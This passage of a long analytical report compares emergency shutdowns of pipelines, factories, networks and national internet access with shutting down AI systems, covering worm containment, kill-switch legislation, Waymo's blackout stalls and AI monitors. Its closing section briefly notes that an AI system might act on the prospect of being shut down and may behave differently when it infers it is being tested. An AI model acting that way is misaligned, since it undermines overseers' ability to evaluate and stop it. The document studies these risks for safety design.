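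Blount told senators that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised control system was worth a shutdown. Under the stopping rule, that is true only if halting a compromised system would prevent more than 100 times the damage the halt caused. A large spill or explosion might meet that test, but he gave no figures. He was also defending his company a month after the event, while the supervisor had less than an hour to decide.

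Colonial began to restart the pipeline on 12 May. By then, drivers had been panic buying, and one senator put the number of petrol stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria compared daily petrol prices across cities to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the general rise in demand after the pandemic. They found an average increase of only 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas, mostly after the pipeline reopened, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). The delay makes sense because fuel moves through the pipeline at about 5 miles an hour, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* notes. Prices don't reflect some of the harm, such as the time people spent queuing and the journeys they could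 not make.

By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had entered the control network. That suggests Colonial could have cut the links between the two networks and kept the pipeline running. But when it halted the pipeline, nobody knew whether the intruders had already crossed over, and if they had, cutting the links would not have made it safe to keep running. Cutting the links might not have prevented the outage either. Blount said the company needed some of its damaged business systems to run the pipeline, so the attack itself, rather than the decision to halt, may have caused part of the six-day stoppage.

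### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack in late August 2025. The shutdown halted production worldwide (Wells, 2025). JLR's UK factories normally build about 1,000 cars a day, according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). They stood idle for about five weeks from 1 September and then restarted in phases.

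The best independent estimate of the cost is £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies UK cyber incidents. Computer Weekly reported that the attack had harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many of them in the car industry's supply chain. The Centre expected JLR itself to bear more than half of the cost, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*.

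Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event to ever* cites a much lower estimate from analysts, who put the losses at around £50 million a week, or about £250 million over the five weeks. The Centre counted much more, including losses at suppliers and the cost of rebuilding computer systems, and expected the effects to last until January 2026.

Neither figure isolates the cost of the decision to shut down. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists business interruption, incident response and recovery among the Centre's measures, and JLR would have had some of those costs even if it had left every unaffected computer running. Separating those costs from the ones the shutdown added would require knowing how far the intruders had got when JLR acted and what they could have reached next. JLR declined to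 comment on the Centre's research, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The estimate shows how expensive it is for a large manufacturer to lose its computers for weeks, but not whether a narrower shutdown would have been enough.

### When nothing happens after a halt

In his written statement, Blount said that Colonial's response "worked" because it stopped the malware from spreading. At the hearing, he said that DarkSide, the criminal group responsible, does not typically attack control systems. If so, the malware might never have reached the pipeline's controls, whatever Colonial did. When no harm follows a halt, the halt may have worked or there may have been no danger.

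If an attack does not spread after a halt, that is almost no evidence of whether the halt was needed. Suppose that ten of 100 similar attacks would spread to the control system if nobody acted, and that a halt stops nine of those ten. If the owners halt every time, they will see no spread in 99 cases. The halt was needless in 90 of these and prevented damage in nine. An owner who thought before the halt that the attack had a 10 per cent chance of spreading if nobody acted should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent after seeing no spread. Judging the decision therefore requires other evidence.

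| Case | What people could check afterwards | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic, 2001 | When each hijacked plane took off | Whether the grounding prevented more hijackings |
| European airspace, 2010 | Ash levels, engine wear and the results of later, looser limits | Whether any cancelled flight would have ended in disaster |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Traces of intruders in the control network | Whether the malware would have spread if the pipeline had kept running |
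| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | The total cost of the incident | How much damage the shutdown prevented |

The 2010 ash closure allows the best comparison because engineers could study the ash while it was in the air, and because another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011. By then, regulators had replaced the zero limit with three zones based on ash density. The disruption lasted only a few days, and the CAA considers its effects on UK airspace much less widespread than those of 2010. Differences in the eruption and the winds may explain some of the improvement, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the new rules reduced the disruption.

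Investigators found no intruders in Colonial's control network, which is good evidence that the danger had not yet arrived when the supervisor acted, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without the shutdown. Halts of similar length can also have quite different costs. In 2016, a leak closed Colonial's petrol line for six days, and wholesale prices jumped to their highest in months. They did not in the 2021 shutdown, partly because the world had more fuel than it needed, according to Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* (2021).

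No such comparison is possible for the 2001 grounding or the JLR shutdown. Nobody can observe what would have happened if planes had kept flying on 11 September, and the published estimates for JLR give little indication of what the intruders might have done. Owners of other systems could make their halts easier to judge by recording, when they stop, what they would expect to find if the danger were real, and by preserving the evidence before making repairs.

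Whether a halt was needed matters less when it causes little disruption. Before 2021, Colonial's whole pipeline had been down only once, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the new date. Few people would now ask whether that stop was justified.

### Making a halt shorter and cheaper

Colonial could stop within 15 minutes because everyone in the company, from field staff to the chief executive, had the authority to stop work for safety reasons, so the supervisor did not need to find an executive at five in the morning. The FAA's response on 11 September shows the same advantage. Its Command Center grounded the country's aircraft without waiting for headquarters, but a request for military help with United 93 had to come from senior officials. Cleveland controllers raised the idea at about 9:36, headquarters was still undecided at 9:49,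 and nobody there ever made the request. The grounding was also easier to carry out because, although the order was new, controllers and pilots land planes every day.

Colonial stopped its pipeline in 15 minutes but needed five days to begin restarting it, even though it had kept the line under pressure to save time. Within hours of the halt, it was running some local lines by hand, which eased the shortage slightly. Its operations team considered running the whole system that way but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount said that many of the employees who knew how to run the pipeline manually had retired or were about to. A manual fallback depends on people who have practised it recently, and a company gradually loses those people as it automates.

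Regulators' power to insist on such a fallback is disputed. In 2022, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed a penalty against Colonial, alleging that the lack of a communication plan for manual operation had made the shortages worse. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that it was unclear whether forcing a company to run its pipeline by hand would make it safer, when the company would prefer to assess the situation first. This is a reasonable objection to requiring manual operation during an incident, but a weak reason not to plan and practise for it, since a company that has prepared can still decide against it.

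Segmentation, or dividing a system so that one part can stop while the others run, also makes a shutdown less disruptive. US air traffic control was already divided into regional centres, so Boston and New York could act before anyone closed the whole country's airspace. JLR's factories, by contrast, all stopped when the company shut down its computers. Segmentation helps only if the owner knows which parts are affected. Colonial had two networks but still shut down completely because nobody could tell whether the intruders were in one or both.

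### Restart criteria

The ash crisis shows most clearly why owners should agree in advance on the conditions for restarting. A limit of 2 milligrams could have kept much of Europe's airspace open from the first day, but regulators, airlines and engine makers spent five days agreeing on it. Breaking Travel News' *New study reveals economic pressures during 2010 ash cloud* reports that a London School of Economics study found airlines had not responded when regulators asked to discuss the ash standards before the crisis, and that commercial pressure then changed the rules within days. The CAA's chief executive denied that airlines had pushed the regulator into anything. Both accounts may be partly right, since pressure could have sped up the work even if test flights and engine data determined the limit.

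The British government was no better prepared. The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reported that in 2009 it had dropped this kind of eruption from its assessment of major risks. The UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) said a parliamentary inquiry had criticised the government for often seeking scientific advice only after an emergency had begun.

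The criteria that came out of the crisis set an ash limit, specified what airlines had to inspect before the next flight, and provided grounds for halting flights again. When dense ash returned on 3 May, airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland while the rest of the UK stayed open. The CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* now defines low contamination as 0.2 to 2 milligrams per cubic metre and medium as 2 to 4. UK airlines may fly in medium contamination only if the CAA has accepted their safety case, a written argument that they can manage the risk. Airlines can prepare the safety case before any ash arrives.

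Colonial had no comparable number to aim for. Its staff scanned the company's systems for malware, restored the ones they needed and inspected the pipeline. The company restarted the pipeline when it judged that this was safe, and returned to normal operation three days later, on 15 May. A search for intruders has no natural end point, because a clean scan may only mean that the scanner can't detect what is there.

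Nobody can set a limit like 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air in advance for an unknown threat, because nobody knows what to measure. The system's owner can still decide in advance who will investigate, which tests they will run first, which parts of the system may restart before the rest, and who has to approve the restart. In April 2010, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had to organise much of this while airports were closed because of volcanic ash.

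## Does disconnecting a computer network stop an attack?

Disconnecting a network protects the machines that an attack has not yet reached. Colonial Pipeline's staff began their shutdown about an hour after finding the ransom note, and some attacks spread much too fast for a response that slow. Governments have sought the power to disconnect whole countries, and several have used it. A national shutdown affects far more people than a company's does, and its security benefit is harder to check.

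### How delay multiplies an infection

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Every infected machine searches for others with the same flaw, so at first the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. Waiting before responding multiplies that number by:

2^(delay/doubling time)

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, a five-minute delay let the number grow by about 10 per cent. The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, and its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers. A one-minute delay allowed seven doublings, which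 multiplied the number of infected machines by about 130.

For a delay of five minutes, the formula gives more than 30 billion machines infected with Slammer, which is impossible. Growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines to infect. The share of vulnerable machines already infected, *i*, grows at a rate of β*i*(1 − *i*), where β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. While *i* is small, growth is almost exactly exponential. As *i* approaches 1, most of the vulnerable machines the worm finds are already infected. Slammer also slowed after about three minutes because its traffic had clogged the network. Even so, it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

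Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single small message that an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a response. A machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 messages a second on average.

Many network operators responded within an hour by blocking the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. *Inside the Slammer Worm* describes this as an ideal case for blocking, since the worm was easy to recognise and little else used that port. The blocks did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. They did reduce the congestion, which had caused most of the harm. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic had disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre. Disconnecting machines that are already infected can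 therefore be worthwhile if they would otherwise keep doing damage.

The operators were also lucky that Slammer was so noisy. If it had stopped spreading after ten minutes and gone dormant, they would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. If it had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

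### How fast and how widely blocking must act

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find out what it would take to contain a worm. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They measured the result after 24 hours, which they considered roughly the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a fix.

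Luck in the first few minutes greatly affects how far a worm spreads. After four hours without any blocking, the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, but in one run in 20 it had infected more than 80 per cent. Moore and colleagues argued that a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. They therefore ran each simulation at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95 per cent of runs stayed below.

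They compared two ways of blocking a worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. Defenders don't need to identify the worm, but they have to keep adding newly infected machines to the list. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a recognisable piece of the worm's code, so one description of that code is enough to stop every identical copy.

With blacklisting, the defenders had 20 minutes from the infection of each machine to detect it, warn everyone else and start the block. An infected machine took about that long to find a victim, because it tried ten addresses a second and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If the defenders blocked most infected machines before those machines could infect others, the outbreak died out; otherwise it kept growing. With content filtering, they could wait two hours.

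These settings make the simulated worm double about every 14 minutes, compared with the 37 minutes measured for the real Code Red. By the same reasoning, blacklisting would have contained the real worm with a reaction time of up to about 53 minutes. Faster worms leave much less time to react, as the table shows.

| Addresses tried per second | Who blocks the worm | Method | Reaction time | Machines infected after 24 hours |
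|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every machine | Blacklisting | 20 minutes | 1% |
| 10 | Every machine | Content filtering | 2 hours | 1% |
| 100 | Every machine | Blacklisting | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | Every machine | Content filtering | 18 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | The 100 largest networks | Content filtering | Under a second | At least 18% |

If a worm tried 1,000 addresses a second, every machine would have to start content filtering within about two minutes. Slammer would have left about as little time, because it tried addresses faster but there were fewer vulnerable machines to find.

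Defenders facing an unfamiliar worm are likely to have the shorter time limits. Before they can filter by content, someone has to capture the worm and find code that distinguishes it from harmless traffic. If the worm rewrites itself with every copy, there may be no such code, and content filtering then works no better than blacklisting. Blacklisting requires less knowledge of the worm, but it depends on detecting infected machines correctly, and a false alarm cuts off a healthy machine.

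The last row of the table comes from a more realistic version of the simulation, in which only some networks filtered the worm's traffic. Moore and colleagues used a map of the internet's connections from the day Code Red broke out and the locations of 338,652 machines it had infected, and assumed a reaction time of two hours. When customers in three-quarters of the internet's member networks filtered the traffic at their own borders, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the machines. When the 40 largest internet providers did the filtering instead, it infected less than 5 per cent. Filtering by large providers is more effective because they also carry traffic between other networks.

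Filters on the 100 largest networks covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between the affected networks. However quickly the filters started, a worm that tried 100 addresses a second could still infect at least 18 per cent of the machines, because it could keep spreading through the remaining routes.

The exact figures apply to the internet of 2001 and to worms that choose addresses at random. Defenders would also need to act within minutes and block almost every route against other fast worms on a well-connected network, because those worms would spread exponentially too. Moore and colleagues concluded that only an automatic system could act in time, and that building one would be daunting.

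Protecting a single network is much easier. During the Code Red outbreak, some administrators gave their own networks some protection by blocking incoming web traffic or isolating infected machines by hand, but the worm continued to spread elsewhere. Hugging Face could likewise protect only its own machines in July 2026.

### The US debate over an internet kill switch

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president order emergency measures during a major cyberattack. Critics called this power an internet kill switch. In his statement on *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman argued that a concerted cyberattack could do as much damage as a conventional military attack, or more. Collins later said that attacks happen at network speed, so the government has to settle everyone's role and authority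 in advance.

The senators also argued that the bill would restrain the president. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close any facility for wire communication. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) called this authority "nearly unchecked". The bill's emergency power would have covered only systems whose disruption could cause a national or regional catastrophe. The president would have had to use "the least disruptive means feasible", tell Congress the reasons, and renew the emergency every 30 days. Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

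According to Collins' speech in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011), the government interpreted a catastrophe as involving a combination of factors such as more than 2,500 immediate deaths, more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year, and mass evacuations lasting over a month. This threshold would have ruled out emergency orders for ordinary cybercrime. But the president could also act against an imminent attack, and would then have to predict whether it would do that much damage, which would be little better than guessing if the attack was unfamiliar.

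In *3 Reasons to Kill the Internet Kill Switch Idea*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that the United States could not isolate itself, because attackers could still get in through satellite phones, small foreign providers or ordinary telephone lines, and could disguise where their traffic came from. He also argued that nobody could predict what else a shutdown would disrupt, from stock exchanges to military logistics, and that a built-in way to shut down the internet would be an enormous security weakness. He thought an error or a malicious hacker would be much more likely to cause a shutdown than a presidential order.

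Slammer's figures support his point about borders. About 43 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States. If the country had cut every foreign link with one infected machine already inside, each copy of the worm would have reached vulnerable machines 43 per cent as often, and the doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 20. Unless congestion slowed it, the worm would still have infected half of the country's vulnerable machines in about five minutes. Cutting the links before the worm arrived could have kept it out, but nobody had warning.

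The same calculation suggests that dividing the network inside the country into isolated segments would work better than closing the border. A worm that enters an isolated office network with 100 vulnerable machines can infect only those 100.

Schneier also claimed that shutting down even part of the internet would do far more damage than it could prevent. He gave no figures, and although the claim is convincing for a nationwide internet shutdown, it is too strong as a general rule. Disconnecting one power company's control system for an hour is also a partial shutdown, and if an intruder were about to damage the grid, it could prevent much more damage than it caused. The 2010 bill was meant for targeted measures of this kind, although its critics doubted that presidents would limit themselves to those.

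### Free speech and the revised bill

In late January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off most of Egypt's internet during mass protests, which gave American civil-liberties groups a real example of a shutdown to cite. The campaign group Free Press (2011) objected that the US bill defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks and balances. The *Lieberman, Collins, Carper Statement on Cybersecurity* called the Egyptian shutdown "totally wrong" and said that the three senators' bill was meant for external attacks.

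That February, they introduced a new version that denied every federal official the authority to "shut down the Internet". It also let owners challenge in court the government's decision to classify their systems as critical. According to CIO's *US bill would prohibit Internet 'kill switch'*, Lieberman said that turning off the internet in the United States was impossible anyway. This is plausible, as Malekos Smith (2016), in *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'*, cites a Dyn Research assessment that the US, with more than 40 providers, was likely to be extremely resistant to disconnection.

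Smaller shutdowns remained open to dispute under the ban, because the president would still have had emergency powers over particular systems. Civil-liberties groups still opposed any broad government authority over the internet, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). The ACLU's *Cybersecurity and Civil Liberties* (2012) accepted that nobody could turn off the whole internet, but warned that the government could threaten free speech by shutting down websites and servers and blocking much of people's access. An official had told Congress in 2010 that the president already had enough legal authority for a cyber emergency, but the administration would name only the 1934 act among the laws it was relying on.

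The senators and the ACLU shared a concern about existing law. The senators wanted to replace a broad and ambiguous power with a more detailed one, while the ACLU wanted Congress to narrow the president's power without creating a new one. Congress passed neither the 2010 bill nor its successors, so the old law stayed in force.

### A quarantine power instead of a kill switch

Laura West, a US Army lawyer at Cyber Command, argued in *Building Cyber Walls* (2021) that existing law does not clearly allow the president to quarantine computers or networks, even during a massive attack.

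Her argument starts from a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills during a strike, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress even in an emergency. West finds no authority in the Constitution for an internet shutdown, and she thinks the 1934 act is a poor basis for one. The act's power over wire communications requires a state or threat of war, which most cyberattacks would not create. Its broader emergency power covers radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Congress added the devices in 1951 because it feared that enemy aircraft and missiles would home in on their signals, so it included only those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, which excludes laptops.

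The senators had said the same act gave the president sweeping power. West's reading fits the history of the law better, but no court had settled the question. She worried that a president with no better option would invoke the act anyway, and that legal challenges would then delay the response.

Officials without clear authority to give orders have to rely on courts and voluntary cooperation. In the DNSChanger case of 2012, the US government got a court's permission to take over servers that criminals had used to spread malicious code. Officials then spent months working with internet providers to cut off the infected computers. West regards the case as proof that quarantines are useful, but also that this procedure could be too slow in an emergency.

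She proposed a national quarantine power modelled on the rules for infectious diseases, under which the US government can isolate people but must respect certain legal rights. In *Internet Quarantines*, Schneier discussed a similar proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft, in which internet providers would isolate infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Both proposals are much narrower than a national shutdown, and Charney's includes a condition for reconnecting.

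The power to quarantine machines would help most against slow attacks. Code Red's victims took 16 days to fix most of the affected machines, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks, so an order to isolate them could have helped even if it came several days late. Slammer spread too fast for any official to sign an order in time to contain it. For an attack that fast, the law would have to authorise automatic blocking in advance, and the designers of the blocks would have to decide how many healthy machines could be cut off by mistake.

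### Shutdowns in Egypt, Iran and Russia

Other governments have gone much further than the US bill would have allowed. West notes that Egypt was relatively easy to disconnect because traffic entered the country through only a few points. The United States had more than 2,500 internet providers when she wrote, though about a dozen carried most of the traffic. Egypt's shutdown shows that a government can disconnect most of a country, but it doesn't test the security argument, because its apparent purpose was to silence critics.

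Iran and Russia have given security reasons for cutting internet access. In June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel, Iran cut off most of its access to the global internet. A government spokeswoman cited cyberattacks on banks and a cryptocurrency exchange, and said that enemy drones were controlled over the internet. From May 2025, Russian authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions, saying that Ukrainian drones used it to navigate.

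Disconnecting a network can block an attacker who works from abroad and needs a connection to the target. It also cuts off guidance to a drone that steers by mobile internet. But intruders may have planted malware before the shutdown, and drones can follow a programmed route or use satellite signals instead. How much disconnecting helps therefore depends on how easily the attacker can switch to another method.

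Ukrainian drones continued to hit Russian refineries after the mobile shutdowns began. The shutdowns may still have helped, since more drones might have got through without them. One test would be to compare how many drones reached their targets with the network on and off, but the result could mislead because the authorities switch it off when they expect an attack. For outsiders to separate the effect of the shutdowns from the effect of their timing, the authorities would need to publish when each shutdown happened and the results of each raid.

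Iran imposed a much longer blackout in 2026, again in wartime. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, reported in June that the state had begun to restore access gradually after 88 days. In October, the country's top cyberspace official said operations against cyber threats had succeeded at critical moments that year, according to Press TV's *Iran 'technically prepared' to counter cybersecurity threats* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster and the official was describing his own government's work, so his claim is not independent evidence that the blackout prevented any attacks. Iran's leaders were also divided on the policy. In September, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported that the country's vice-president had criticised blanket internet shutdowns.

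### Who bears the cost

West cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study, which estimated that a year of internet shutdowns had cost the affected countries $2.4 billion. She contrasts this with the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which malicious code spread from Ukraine to at least 130 countries and cost about $10 billion. The comparison supports shutdowns only if one would have stopped NotPetya in time. The Brookings figure is also a poor guide to what a shutdown would cost in a country that depends more on the internet.

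A long shutdown costs more than a short one, so it needs much stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that a national shutdown costs $50 million a day and would prevent half of the damage from a $10 billion attack. Under the stopping rule, a one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 1 per cent. An 88-day shutdown would cost $4.4 billion, so the chance would have to be above 88 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a brief disconnection to repair vulnerable machines is much easier to justify than an open-ended blackout.

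People also find ways around shutdowns. West mentions virtual private networks, which route traffic through another computer to evade blocks, and mesh networks, in which nearby devices pass messages directly to one another. She compares a shutdown to closing every road, railway and airport into Washington: people could still walk in. A shutdown can reduce traffic even if a few people get through, but that can be enough to defeat its purpose if the aim is to keep out a determined attacker, who may need only one connection. Such an attacker is also likely to have better equipment than the average citizen, so a blackout can cut off millions of ordinary users without stopping the attacker.

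Governments often shut down the internet for political reasons. The campaign group Access Now, whose figures West cites, counted 75 government internet shutdowns worldwide in 2016 and 196 in 2018. Governments mostly cited public safety or national security, but the actual reasons often included protests and political instability. India, a democracy, shut down the internet more often than any other country, sometimes to prevent cheating in exams. Russia passed a law in 2019 that lets the government cut off foreign internet traffic in the name of security.

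A government with the legal power to suspend internet services may rarely use it. The United Kingdom has had this power since 2003, with a 30-day limit on emergencies and a right to redress for abuse, and West wrote in 2021 that no government had yet used it. But time limits alone offer weak protection. A president could have renewed emergency measures twice under the 120-day limit in the US bill of 2010, without asking Congress for approval, and kept them in place for as long as Iran's 88-day blackout.

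## How do AI systems differ from plants and networks?

Plant shutdowns are dependable when instruments detect the danger in time, the plant has a safe state, the safety layer is independent of the normal controls, a valve or breaker acts directly on the cause, and operators test the whole sequence. General-purpose AI falls short on all five conditions, to a degree that depends on what people use it for. An AI model is easier to stop than a refinery in one respect, because its owner can save it and restart it unchanged. But an AI system, unlike a refinery, might act on the prospect of a shutdown.

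### No single measurement of danger

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of a tank's pressure gauge. A model can do harm by breaking into a computer, giving bad medical advice or helping someone commit fraud, and no single quantity rises before all of these. Companies instead test models for particular dangerous abilities and set thresholds on the results. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Singapore Consensus* that such tests miss much of the complexity of the real world. Tests of an AI system's values can also give very different results after simple changes to the experiment.

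Imprecise measurement can make a trigger useless. The tank, for example, normally runs at 10 bar and bursts at 20. If its gauge could be off by 5 bar either way, it could show 15 both when the tank is normal and when it is about to burst, and no trip point would separate the two. Song and colleagues want more precise ways of measuring AI risk partly so that developers can use smaller safety margins.

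An AI system may also behave differently when it infers that it is being tested, as researchers have already observed. A gauge in a plant can be inaccurate, but its reading doesn't change because it is being inspected.

### When stopping isn't safe

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that this process caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, replies slowed down, and some cars sat at intersections waiting. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 17:55.

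A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At nine a minute, nobody waits long. At 12 a minute, the queue grows by two every minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting and the last will wait 11 minutes for an answer. These invented figures show how a procedure can work all afternoon and then fail within an hour. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted the confirmation rule out of caution early in its deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

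Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

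Those were a small share of the stops, but some did serious harm. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city conceded that the effects of the cars were hard to separate from those of the power cut.

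Stopping and asking for help is a sensible safe state for one car on an ordinary day, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars did it in a dark city. Song and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if their tools treat every car separately.

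The suspension also acted only indirectly on the cause of the harm. It stopped new rides immediately, but cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. The city received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. This is a good trigger because it would work whatever had caused the outage, as long as the cars could still reach the company's staff. So an AI system with one narrow job can come closer to meeting the first condition than a general-purpose model can. The safety engineer Philip Koopman wanted more, and argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

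Waymo paused its San Francisco service twice in November 2026. The first pause came after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The second came days later, at four in the morning, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping early strands far fewer cars, though passengers lose their rides. It also requires a forecast, which nobody has for an unknown threat.

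### One model with many uses

A valve in a chemical plant closes one pipe, but a single hosted AI model may help students with homework, write software for a bank and manage a clinic's appointments. If the danger comes from one customer, the provider can suspend that customer's account. But a fault in the weights is present in every copy of the model, so a stop that covers all the dangerous uses will also interrupt the harmless ones.

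Accidental outages give some idea of what that would be like. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that such failures are common, but that all three happening at once is unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that one infrastructure fault at Anthropic affected Claude's website, coding tool and API. Nobody had confirmed a common cause for the three companies' failures. Grok's outage was the longest confirmed, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (eWeek).

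Most businesses can go a few hours without a chatbot, but a shutdown during a safety investigation could last much longer. More firms now build AI into their daily operations, and in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, the analyst Charlie Dai called it "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on". In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advised organisations to plan for a shutdown.

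Keeping an account with a second provider helps if one provider fails alone, but the September outages show that customers can't rely on it. A deliberate shutdown could be harder to plan around than an accident. If investigators suspected a flaw that several companies' models shared, they might want to stop all of those models together. If they stopped only one, its customers might switch to the others and overload them.

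Dependence can also grow while the shutdown equipment stays the same. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes a society that comes to rely on a powerful AI system, possibly for its existence, and then loses it. On a smaller scale, a clinic that hasn't needed its paper records for five years may no longer have staff who can use them, as Colonial Pipeline found with manual operation. Each year of reliable service can therefore increase the harm a shutdown would do, and with it the probability of danger needed to justify one.

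### AI in the safety layer

AI companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. OpenAI, for example, uses one to read its agents' reasoning. Song and colleagues list several similar proposals, such as having a weaker but trusted model monitor a stronger one, or having a system with no goals of its own block dangerous actions.

A good reason for this is that people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. Song and colleagues also cite Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller generally has to be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. This supports using a complex system to decide when to stop, but the switch itself can stay simple, since cutting the power to a chip takes no more intelligence when the chip is running a clever program. A company can use AI to raise the alarm without putting it in the equipment that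 carries out the stop.

An AI monitor weakens the independence of the safety layer. If it is a copy of the model it watches, or shares much of that model's training data, it may miss the same dangers, as identical sensors do. If the monitor and the agents run on the same hosted model, stopping that model also switches off the monitor, and investigators might lose other tools when they most need them.

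People can also be a shared weak point. According to the SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to the hotline for police and firefighters. The emergency line was therefore not independent of the normal operation that had gone wrong.

AI companies rarely rehearse a full shutdown, partly because a realistic rehearsal would interrupt service for every customer. Accidental outages test whether engineers can restart a service, but not whether anyone would decide to stop it in time. After the blackout, San Francisco asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and practise them with city agencies, both on paper and on the road. It wanted the requirements to increase with fleet size, which is sensible because Waymo's confirmation rule had already passed several real tests when there were fewer simultaneous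 requests.

### What makes AI easier to stop

Fukushima's reactors needed water and electricity for days after they shut down, but a halted AI model needs neither. Its weights stay in storage, and the chips that were running it cool down on their own. The model therefore has a good safe state, although the hospitals, firms and vehicles that depend on it may not.

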